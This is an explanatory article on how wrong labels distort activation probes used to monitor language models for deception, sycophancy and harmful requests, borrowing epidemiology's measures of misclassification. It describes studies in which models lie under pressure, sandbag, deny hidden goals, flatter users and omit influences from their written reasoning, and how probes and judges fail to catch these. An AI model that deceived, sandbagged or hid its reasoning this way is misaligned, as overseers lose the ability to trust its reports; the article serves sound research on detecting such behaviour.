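# How noisy labels distort probes trained on model-generated examples of misbehaviour

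## Probes, their labels and the measures of labelling error

A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal computations instead of the text the model writes. It scores that text for some property, such as whether it contains a lie or a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers train probes on transcripts already labelled as containing the behaviour or not, and some of the labels are always wrong. Most of the transcripts and many of the labels come from language models, and a probe learns from a wrong label as readily as from a right one. Epidemiologists, who study how often diseases occur in populations and why, have dealt with the same problem for decades, because patients misremember what they did and registers contain wrong diagnoses. Their terms for it apply to probes almost unchanged.

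### Activations and linear probes

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. The model uses these lists, called activations, to produce the next token, and they are not normally kept. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 account of the safeguards on the company's Claude models, describes them as "used, then discarded". A probe takes the activations as input before they are discarded.

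The simplest design is linear. Take one layer, usually somewhere in the middle, and reduce the transcript to a single vector x, either by keeping only the activations at the last token or by averaging over all of them. Then choose a vector of weights w of the same length and a constant b. The score is

s(x) = w · x + b

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction a transcript lies. The probe flags the transcript if its score is above a threshold. Only w and b are learned, and there are two standard ways to learn them.

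Difference of means needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of every transcript with a positive label, call the result μ₊, do the same for the negative labels to get μ₋, and set

w = μ₊ − μ₋

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) propose the difference-of-means probe as a simple alternative to logistic regression for telling true statements from false ones. Its direction, w, is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and the natural threshold is halfway between those averages. They also give a refined version, known as linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies w by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix and so gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each class.

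Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that make the given labels as probable as possible. It converts each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and minimises the cross-entropy

L(w, b) = − Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. If a transcript has a positive label and the probe gives it a probability of 0.99, it adds about 0.01 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The transcripts that fit their labels worst therefore pull hardest on w.

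Difference of means and logistic regression can produce very different probes. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, ran both on the same activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether it would obey the developer or the user when their instructions clashed. At its best layer, difference of means reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, and logistic regression 0.92. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.069 across layers, which is close to a right angle. According to Marks and Tegmark, this can happen when another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, because logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference, while difference of means keeps pointing from the false examples to the true ones. Neither method is always better. *The Confidence Manifold*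 (2026), on probes for whether a model's answer is correct, favours averages when labels are scarce, arguing that with a few dozen examples a mean is easier to estimate than a separating boundary.

The effect of label errors depends on how training uses the label, and both methods use it only to sort transcripts into two classes. Difference of means averages each class separately, and logistic regression applies a different half of the loss to each. Developers also train larger probes, some of them small neural networks that combine many tokens and layers, but the label is still their only information about which class a transcript belongs to.

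### What developers want them for

Low cost is a large part of probes' appeal. The monitored model already computes the activations, so the only extra expense is running the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed comparably to a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen all traffic for harmful content and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the one it replaced.

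Another reason, specific to deception, is that the text may not show that the model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had each deny the same goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, so a monitor that saw only text had no basis for telling them apart. A probe on the activations separated the two sets almost perfectly.

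Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, poses a milder version of the same problem, since agreement is proper when the user is right. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the negative training examples for a sycophancy probe were genuine agreements, so the probe could not succeed by detecting agreement alone. Researchers also use such probes to find where in a network a behaviour shows up. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) does this by fitting a separate logistic regression to each layer and each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens).

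### Where the training examples come from

Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour, and real ones are scarce. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models seldom deceive spontaneously. Their training set, which they believe is the largest and most diverse of its kind, holds 163,016 transcripts. Of these, 76% are older examples with an added follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and an honest or dishonest reply. Another 18% come from settings designed to bring out lies (deception games, instructions to lie and disreputable personas).

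In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with one to ten real positives and asked GPT-4o-mini to write more. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones would have. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Google DeepMind had cybersecurity experts to curate and label short prompts, but still used synthetic conversations for attacks that unfold over several turns.

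People can't carefully read 163,016 transcripts, so the labels usually come from how the transcripts were produced, from a written rule, or from a second model acting as judge. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. In several of them, the instruction given to the model determines the label, so an example counts as honest if the model was told to be honest and deceptive if it was told to lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples that researchers could confidently label as deceptive or honest.

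### How researchers score a probe

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. The difference-of-means probes in *The Confidence Manifold* reached between 0.72 and 0.91, and the sycophancy probe whose negatives included the genuine agreements reached 0.940 in cross-validation.

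AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but of little use for predicting how a probe will perform in operation. A working monitor needs a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of negatives it flags at that threshold, and its recall is the share of positives it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. To compare probes on equal terms, researchers fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the recall at that rate.

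AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can give quite different impressions of how well a probe works. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a lot could go wrong, such as requests for medical advice. Their chosen design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. At those rates, a monitor applied to a million conversations, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, would catch 430 of the high-stakes ones and raise 9,990 false alarms. This is why Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

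Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which transcripts are positive. Researchers have only labels to go by, so labelling errors can distort both the probe's training and its evaluation.

### True status and label

A transcript's true status is whether it shows the misbehaviour. Its label is the status the labeller recorded, and the labeller may be a prompt condition, a rule, a person or a judge model. There are four possible combinations of true status and label.

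The running example is a set of 10,000 transcripts, of which 2,000 are truly deceptive and 8,000 are honest. The labeller correctly labels 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 90% of the honest ones. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Truly deceptive | Truly honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled deceptive | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Labelled honest | 400 | 7,200 | 7,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

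Each column of the table shows how the labeller labels one kind of transcript. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive transcripts that get a positive label, here 1,600/2,000 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of truly negative transcripts that get a negative label, here 7,200/8,000 = 0.90. Sensitivity is calculated in the same way as a probe's recall, and specificity in the same way as one minus a probe's false-positive rate. Separate names are useful because the labeller and the probe each make their own errors.

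Somebody who trains a probe sees the labels but not the true classes. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive labels that are right, here 1,600/2,400 = 0.667. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative labels that are right, here 7,200/7,600 = 0.947. Although 88% of the labels are correct overall, one in three transcripts labelled "deceptive" is honest. Deception also appears more common than it is, at 24% of transcripts instead of 20%.

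The reason lies in the base rate, the share of transcripts that are truly positive. Write it as π. Then

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

and when π is small, the errors made on the many negatives swamp the correct labels on the few positives. Give the same labeller 10,000 transcripts with only 100 deceptive ones among them. It marks 80 of those correctly, along with 990 honest ones, and PPV drops to 0.075. Sensitivity and specificity have not moved. A PPV measured on one dataset therefore says little about another with a different mix.

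Youden's J condenses sensitivity and specificity into one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the running example, J is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. This is the gap between the rate at which deceptive transcripts receive a positive label (0.80) and the rate at which honest ones do (0.10). J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses, whatever proportion of transcripts it labels positive, because guessing gives both kinds of transcript a positive label at the same rate. Accuracy is a poor substitute for J because a labeller that called all 10,000 transcripts honest would be right 80% of the time but have a J of 0.

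Filling in such a table for real data requires a better way of finding the true status of at least some transcripts. Epidemiologists call this the reference standard, and it is usually too slow or expensive to apply to everything. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the verdicts of a strong model, Claude Fable 5, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset were wrong. That figure is low, but it is affected by any mistakes in Claude Fable 5's verdicts. A single error rate also doesn't show how many of the wrong labels are missed lies and how many are false accusations.

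### Misclassification in epidemiology

In *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024) list three main types of bias in a study: confounding, selection bias and information bias. Misclassification is a form of information bias in which a study puts people in the wrong category, for example by counting an exposed person as unexposed or a sick person as healthy.

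Research on night-shift work and breast cancer is a good example, because much of it relies on what women remember about their working hours. *Validity of self-reported night shift work among women* (Vestergaard, Haug and colleagues, 2024) compares Danish hospital employees' survey answers with day-by-day payroll records for 225 women with breast cancer and 1,800 matched controls without it. According to the payroll records, 58 of the patients had worked nights by the study's definition, and 50 of them said so, a sensitivity of 86.2%. Of the 167 who had not, 138 said so, a specificity of 82.6%. Among the controls, sensitivity was 80.6% and specificity 83.7%. J is therefore 0.69 for patients and 0.64 for controls, so by this measure the women's memories were about as accurate as the labeller in the running example. In each group, payroll records confirmed night work for about 63% of the women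 who reported it.

The difference in sensitivity would worry epidemiologists, because a woman with cancer may search her past for a cause and so remember night shifts that a healthy woman forgets. Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, a comment on the Danish study, call such errors by their standard name, recall bias. "Recall" here means memory, not the recall of a probe. It is uncertain whether recall bias was present in the Danish study. The gap of 5.6 percentage points has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −4.8 to 16.0, because it is based on only 58 patients who had worked nights.

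This example maps fairly directly onto probes. A woman's answer corresponds to the label, her actual working hours to the true status, and the payroll records to the reference standard. The activations correspond to the disease, since the researcher wants to learn how they relate to the true status. Machine-learning researchers have started to make this connection. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat each label from a human annotator as an imperfect measurement of an underlying true label. They separate the errors due to the difficulty of the item, the lasting habits of the annotator and passing circumstances such as fatigue, and object to the custom of treating all error as random noise.

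The effect of label errors depends heavily on what they correlate with. Nondifferential error is label error that is unrelated to the activations given the true status, as when a script flips a fixed share of labels at random. Differential error is label error that depends on something the activations also encode, given the true status, as when a judge model labels honest answers as dishonest because their style is hesitant. Shared error occurs when the training and test labels contain the same mistakes, usually because one labeller produced both. For instance, McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o both to filter their training examples and to label their test sets, which could introduce shared error. However, they also labelled subsets of the test data by hand and found high agreement.

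## How examples of misbehaviour get their labels, and the errors each method makes

Researchers label examples of misbehaviour in six main ways. Most of these methods record something easier to observe than the misbehaviour itself, such as an instruction to lie or a change of answer after a user objects. This sign usually coincides with the misbehaviour. When it doesn't, each method tends to make mainly one type of error, either labelling transcripts without misbehaviour as positive, which lowers specificity, or missing real cases, which lowers sensitivity.

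### The instruction as the label

The method that takes the least work is to use the instruction to lie or to be honest as the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) inserts the same factual statement after an honest and after a dishonest system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so the model doesn't choose whether to lie. The paper leaves out the last five tokens, which would reveal whether the statement is true, and trains the probe to predict which prompt came first.

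Medical researchers do something similar when they compare patients by the treatment a trial assigned them rather than the treatment they took. If 80% of the treatment group take the drug and nobody in the control group does, the difference between the groups is only 80% of the drug's average effect on those who take it.

For a language model, obedience plays the part of taking the pills. Let L₁ be the rate at which the model lies when told to lie, and L₀ the rate at which it lies when told to be honest. The PPV of the label is then L₁, and its NPV is 1 − L₀. If the two instructions are equally common, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the label matches what the model did at a rate of

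½ [(1 − L₀) + L₁]

Jayabahu's experiments show how much the sensitivity and specificity of labels can differ. In his game, the system prompt states a secret bit, and the model is instructed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma-2-9B lied in 79.7% of rival trials and told allies the truth every time. At those rates, someone who labelled 1,000 trials of each kind by the user's role alone would correctly label 797 lies and 1,000 honest answers, but would mislabel 203 honest answers as lies. Sensitivity would be 1 and specificity 1,000/1,203, or 0.83. Qwen2.5-14B lied in 93.7% of rival trials and told the truth in 99.6% of ally trials, so most of the errors would again be honest answers labelled as lies.

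Unlike a pill that a trial patient never takes, an instruction affects the activations even if the model disobeys it. Jayabahu inserted responses that gave no value for the bit, so that no transcript contained a lie, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart. He also tested whether such probes could pick out the actual lies among responses to the deceptive instruction. Only two of the five tests had enough examples of both lies and other responses, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. It seems that a probe can do very well on instruction labels without detecting lies.

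Several methods partly reduce these errors. In *"Did you lie?"* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't knowingly give a false one. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), O'Brien, Seto and colleagues generate sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses by adding or omitting a false belief held by the user, then use a judge model to check that each response is of the intended kind. Von Klinski and colleagues separate lying from obedience by telling the model to give the wrong answer to a yes/no question and including both answers in the training set. The correct answer is labelled honest even though it disobeys the instruction.

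Long transcripts need labels for individual steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave some software agents a hidden side task and had a judge model find the first step at which each agent pursued it. Earlier steps count as negatives. Labelling the whole run by its instruction would have wrongly made those steps positives.

### Contradiction of a stated belief

A second method compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when that pressure is absent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version, which has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance by giving it the role of a company spokesman. Three neutral prompts ask about the same fact to establish the model's belief, and for yes/no facts two indirect questions test whether that belief is stable. A judge model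 converts every response to a value (yes, no or a number), and a program labels the pressured response a lie if its value differs from the belief.

The procedure errs mainly by missing lies. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude lies of omission, and they don't count a response as a lie if it is evasive or if the model's neutral answers show no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, the lowest rate listed, and no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%, so at least 27% of Claude's responses were neither lies nor plainly honest. If someone training a probe uses these responses as negatives, the probe learns to treat evasion as honest.

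Small choices in scoring change which examples get a label. *MASK*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, describes two rules for unclear answers to the consistency questions. The default rule ignores those answers, while the strict rule discards the whole example if any answer is unclear.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. This check tests how well the judge reads the responses, but not whether the model still held its neutral belief under pressure. If it didn't, the method would label a sincere statement as a lie. To limit this, Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

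Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid much of the problem in their training data by using only statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as the output of a tool. A reader can check the label without knowing anything about the model. This method also loses sensitivity, because it leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

### An answer that changes after a hint

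The usual way to label sycophancy is to ask the model a question, have the user express a view or a doubt, and ask again. If the model moves to the user's position, the example is labelled positive. But models also change their answers for other reasons, so this method can produce false positives.

A control arm can show how many of the changes are sycophantic. In an invented example, a model has answered "no" to 2,000 yes/no questions. The user then says that the answer is "yes" for a random half of them and "no" for the rest.

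| User's view | Model changes to "yes" | Model stays with "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| "No" | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

In the first row, 12% of answers move towards the user, and the usual rule labels all 120 sycophantic. In the second row, 8% move away from the user. Sycophancy can't explain those, so they measure how often the model switches to "yes" anyway. If it switches at random just as often in the first row, about 80 of the 120 changes there are random too, and

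PPV ≈ (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.12 = 0.33

Epidemiologists use the same formula for the attributable fraction among the exposed, for example the share of smokers' lung cancers that smoking caused.

The labeller is better than its low PPV makes it look. It correctly labels 880 of the 960 answers in the first row that weren't sycophantic. That is a specificity of 0.92, slightly higher than in the running example. PPV is only half as high because sycophancy is rare here, at 4% of answers, whereas 20% of the transcripts in the running example are deceptive.

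The calculation assumes that random switches to "yes" are equally common whichever view the user expresses. But agreement from the user may make the model less likely to switch at random, in which case the second row understates random switching and PPV is below a third. Or the model may sometimes react against the user, which would inflate the second row and make the PPV estimate too low. A third arm, in which the user repeats the question without expressing a view, would help to distinguish these cases. The estimate is also imprecise. Even with 1,000 questions in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for PPV runs from about 0.13 to 0.49. Nor can the estimate be used to correct individual labels, because it doesn't identify which 40 of the 120 changes were sycophantic.

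Some recent tests of sycophancy have parts of this design. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gives the model each item with different user stances, ten times per stance. *SyPS* (2026) compares the effect of validation-seeking or distressed prompts with that of a neutral one. The training data for probes often has no such comparison. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* trains probes on a model's reactions to a polite doubt ("are you sure?"). Gemma-3-4B abandoned a correct answer in 21% of cases, which counts as sycophancy, and replaced a wrong answer with a correct one in 11%, which counts as a beneficial correction. The beneficial corrections can't serve as the control, because the user expressed doubt in those cases too. One probe identified the sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy, which shows that activations predict which answers flip, but not what caused them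 to flip.

A real change of mind can also be rational rather than sycophantic, because a prompt designed to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence (*BASIL*, 2025). A control arm won't catch these cases, because the evidence moves answers in the same direction as flattery would.

The wording of the hint matters a great deal. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark whose creators found that models give in more often to an objection raised before they answer than to one raised afterwards (61.75% against 56.52% on one set of mathematics problems). But the two kinds of objection also differ in content. At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the early objection includes an alternative answer ("I think the answer is B"), while the late one is only a statement that the model is wrong.

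Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five model and task combinations they tested. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, early objections now produced 33.1 points less agreement than late ones. The pattern across levels of pressure supports their explanation. In free-form answers from the same model, naming made a difference of 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest levels, but only a few points at the two strongest, where SycEval's late objection already names an answer.

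The second confound is the formatting instruction that benchmarks include so that a program can grade the reply. On 36 questions that two small models both answered correctly without an objection, moving this instruction from the objection to the original question raised the rate of caving by 19.0 points in one model and lowered it by 7.8 in the other. The wording of the two instructions differed slightly, so position may not be the whole cause. Still, two templates may produce sets of sycophancy labels that contain quite different cases, even for the same model and questions.

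Sampling each answer only once adds another error. A model that changes its answer under pressure a fifth of the time will usually keep it in its single most likely response, so Gupta and colleagues drew 20 responses per question. A label based on that one response misses the tendency, which also makes the changed-answer method less sensitive.

### A judge model's verdict

A judge model reads the transcript and a definition of the misbehaviour, then returns a label. Judges can work on any transcript, including ones where nobody gave an instruction or planted a hint, and researchers often use them where simpler rules fail. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) takes its labels for instructed deception from the system prompt and its labels for spontaneous deception from a judge. Any difference it finds between the two kinds of deception could therefore be partly due to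 the different labelling methods.

Whether a judge loses sensitivity or specificity depends mostly on its prompt. A rule such as "if in doubt, it is not a lie" makes the judge miss more lies, and a broad definition that includes exaggeration and half-truths makes it flag more innocent text. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) lists judges' own biases among the weaknesses of using them to measure sycophancy. People aren't a perfect standard either. When Gupta and colleagues had four annotators label 48 responses, the judge agreed with the majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), while pairs of annotators averaged 0.63.

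*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study by members of the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic staff, contains the largest comparison of a judge's labels with labels that take less work to produce. It covers 12 situations in which models might lie, with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Some situations come from MASK. In others, a model denies an ability or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), explains an answer without mentioning the cue that determined it, or agrees with a user against its own stated belief. Another, called self-sycophancy, tests whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own.

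The original labels came from signals available when the examples were made, such as a drop in performance under pressure or more agreement after a hint. Hopkins and colleagues found these labels noisy and had GPT-5 review the examples with access to the correct answers and other background. This changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% in self-sycophancy. The two sycophancy settings accounted for most of the difference in lie rates, and GPT-5 often ruled that the behaviour there was not a lie. Hopkins and colleagues attribute this to the random changes described above, because a hint sometimes shifted answers in both directions and the original rule counted every shift towards the user as sycophancy.

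GPT-5's changes to the labels are not necessarily corrections. It was chosen as the judge based on its agreement with one human annotator, which was 100% for sycophancy, 80% for the factual MASK cases and 60% for games, with at most ten examples in each category. Even agreement on ten out of ten examples is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. Some of the changes may also reflect disagreement about what counts as a lie. Still, the direction of the changes suggests that the original sycophancy labels lacked specificity.

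Hopkins and colleagues then used the reviewed labels to train lie detectors. The detectors were Gemma-3 models, not probes, with extra training to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" about a transcript. Each detector trained on half of the lie types. On those types its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the same model without the extra training. Longer training and more varied data did not close the gap. Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability, such as denying an ability to draw with text characters, did recognise another, such as deliberately playing chess badly. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

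The study offers three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. For example, it picks an option because a star marks it, then writes a plausible justification from the content of the question, with no record of the star's role. The second is that some labelled lies may be reflexes. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model that is unsure may go along with the framing of a question. The 46% instability in self-sycophancy fits this, since a detector trained on such labels would learn to recognise agreement. The third is that a prompt may change what the model believes, so that a contradiction between two contexts isn't a lie and the label is wrong.

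The failure to transfer doesn't by itself show that bad labels caused it. Only the last two explanations involve doubtful labels. In the first, the label can be right and the detector still unable to learn from it. Even if none of the three applied, a detector trained on flawless labels could fail to transfer because it had learned the format of each setting, which predicts the label well within that setting and poorly outside it. Random label errors should also have lowered the scores on the familiar lie types, and a score of 0.95 leaves little room for them. Systematic errors are harder to rule out, because a detector can learn them and score higher as a result. A better test would train one detector on the original labels and another on the reviewed ones, then compare both on unfamiliar lie types that people had checked by hand.

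### Intent stated in the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the reasoning contains an explicit plan to mislead. Labelling examples by whether they contain such a plan probably has high specificity, at least outside fiction and role-play. It is less sensitive, because models often leave what influenced them out of their written reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models acknowledge a hint when it changes their answer. The study gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Among the cases where the answer changed, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For sycophancy hints, where the user suggests an answer, the average was 53.9%. Labelling a response as sycophantic only if the reasoning admits it would therefore have a sensitivity of about 0.54. The true sensitivity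 may be somewhat higher, because some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint and should not count as missed cases.

Labels also depend on which text the labeller checks and how it classifies that text. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, close to chance.

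Cooney and colleagues use stated intent differently, to make sure that their positive examples are real. They work with model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial, or may repeat it by rote. In a survey of seven families of model organisms, the team found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The team also reports noisy labels in part of Liars' Bench, a set of tests for lie detectors. They trained 13 models of their own and discarded any training example whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. One model, for instance, reasons that it knows the user is female, then tells her that it has no information about her gender.

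Labelling lies from the model's written reasoning gives more trustworthy positives, but it selects the lies that are easiest to spot there. A judge with access to the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, compared with 0.65 and 0.52 for two kinds of probe. Cooney and colleagues attribute the judge's lead partly to this selection. A probe trained on such examples would see few false positives but no examples of models that lie without writing it down, which is the opposite of the problem with instruction labels.

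### Text written to order

Examples of harmful intent often come from a language model that has been told to write them, as in the synthetic attack conversations behind Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes. The text is labelled harmful because the model was instructed to make it harmful. As in the first method, the label assumes that a model followed its instructions, but here that model is the writer rather than the monitored model. If the writer refuses or produces something milder than requested, harmless text gets labelled harmful, which lowers the probe's specificity.

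How often generated conversations fail to match their labels depends heavily on the instructions. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) covers invented text-message scams, labelled by how the victim was supposed to react. In the first version of the dataset, 49.8% of the conversations didn't match their labels. Better prompts, more varied characters and fixed outcomes for two of the victims reduced the share of corrected labels to 3.9% in the second version, which has about 11,000 conversations. That figure is a minimum, because the audit's expanded rules produced another 5,734 findings that nobody had yet sorted into real errors and false alarms.

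Filtering also helps. For *ATBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of safe and unsafe behaviour by software agents, five reviewers read every transcript that passed automatic filters and changed only five verdicts. Four of these changed from unsafe to safe, as one would expect when the generator fails to produce the unsafe behaviour requested. The finer labels were less accurate, and reviewers made 165 corrections to the recorded source of risk, type of failure or harm.

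Audits of this kind have a longer history in image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Northcutt and colleagues examined ten standard test sets and found that label errors could change the ranking of models. In safety data, *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging text against written policies, changed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe chatbot responses, and 14.44% of those in ToxicChat, a collection of messages to chatbots. Three human auditors had to agree on every change. However, the audit covered only items that were labelled safe but that the system had flagged as violations. It gives some evidence about the labels' sensitivity, because it could find harmful text that the original labellers had missed, but none about their specificity, because it could not find harmless text that they had labelled harmful.

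Labels can also produce false positives. XSafety and MultiJail are sets of prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, but some of the prompts are innocuous in themselves, so labelling every prompt in the sets unsafe would be wrong. *PolyGuard* (2025) instead has GPT-4o label the prompts twice, with instructions from two different safety classifiers, because the instructions affect the result. Keyword-based labels are common in public datasets and produce many false positives and false negatives, according to *Protect* (2025), whose developers sell safety filters. Matching stock phrases to label whether a model refused a harmful request has a similar weakness, because a reply without such a phrase may comply, comply in part or refuse in other words. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) had a second model read 264 replies to find out which.

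Many of these apparent errors are disagreements about policy. CourtGuard's auditors applied rules from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons, which BeaverTails' labellers had not used. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses a guard model to relabel BeaverTails and a related dataset, and states that it does so because its criteria differ from the original ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven moderation benchmarks but reports each one separately because each follows its source's policy. A probe trained on a mix of such datasets can therefore receive opposite labels for the same kind of request, even if every labeller applied their own policy correctly.

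## Label errors unrelated to the activations

Nondifferential error is the easiest kind to analyse. Put as a formula, it means that

P(label = 1 | true status, x) = P(label = 1 | true status)

for every vector of activations x. The error rates of the two classes don't have to be equal. In the running example they are 20% for deceptive transcripts and 10% for honest ones.

Epidemiologists distinguish errors in the exposure (who took the drug) from errors in the outcome (who fell ill). An error in a probe's label can act as either, depending on how the probe is fitted. Difference of means groups examples by label and compares the groups' activations, much as a study compares the health of people who did and didn't take a drug, so a wrong label acts as a misclassified exposure. Logistic regression predicts the label from the activations, so a wrong label acts as a misclassified outcome.

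### Why a difference of means shrinks

Let μ₁ be the average activations of the truly deceptive transcripts and μ₀ those of the honest ones. Among the transcripts labelled deceptive, a share equal to the PPV really are deceptive. If the errors are unrelated to the activations, these transcripts are a random sample of all the deceptive ones, so apart from chance their average is also μ₁. The honest transcripts mixed in with them average μ₀. The same reasoning applies to the negative labels, which gives

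μ₊ = PPV × μ₁ + (1 − PPV) × μ₀

μ₋ = (1 − NPV) × μ₁ + NPV × μ₀

and, after subtraction,

μ₊ − μ₋ = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

The multiplier PPV + NPV − 1 is the attenuation factor. In the running example it is 0.667 + 0.947 − 1 = 0.614, so the probe's vector w is 61.4% as long as it should be. It still points the right way. Since multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, a probe trained on enough of these labels has the same AUROC against the true status as one trained on perfect labels. (Its AUROC against the faulty labels is lower.)

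The natural threshold, halfway between the two observed averages, does move. It is only 36% of the way from μ₀ to μ₁, which is too close to the honest transcripts. If both classes are normally distributed with means two standard deviations apart, the false-positive rate rises from 15.9% to 23.6%, and the share of lies missed falls from 15.9% to 10.0%.

The attenuation factor also depends on the base rate π. If q is the share of transcripts with a positive label, then

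PPV + NPV − 1 = J × π(1 − π) / [q(1 − q)]

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, J stays at 0.70, but the factor falls from 0.71 when half of the transcripts are deceptive to 0.614 when a fifth are and 0.073 when 1% are.

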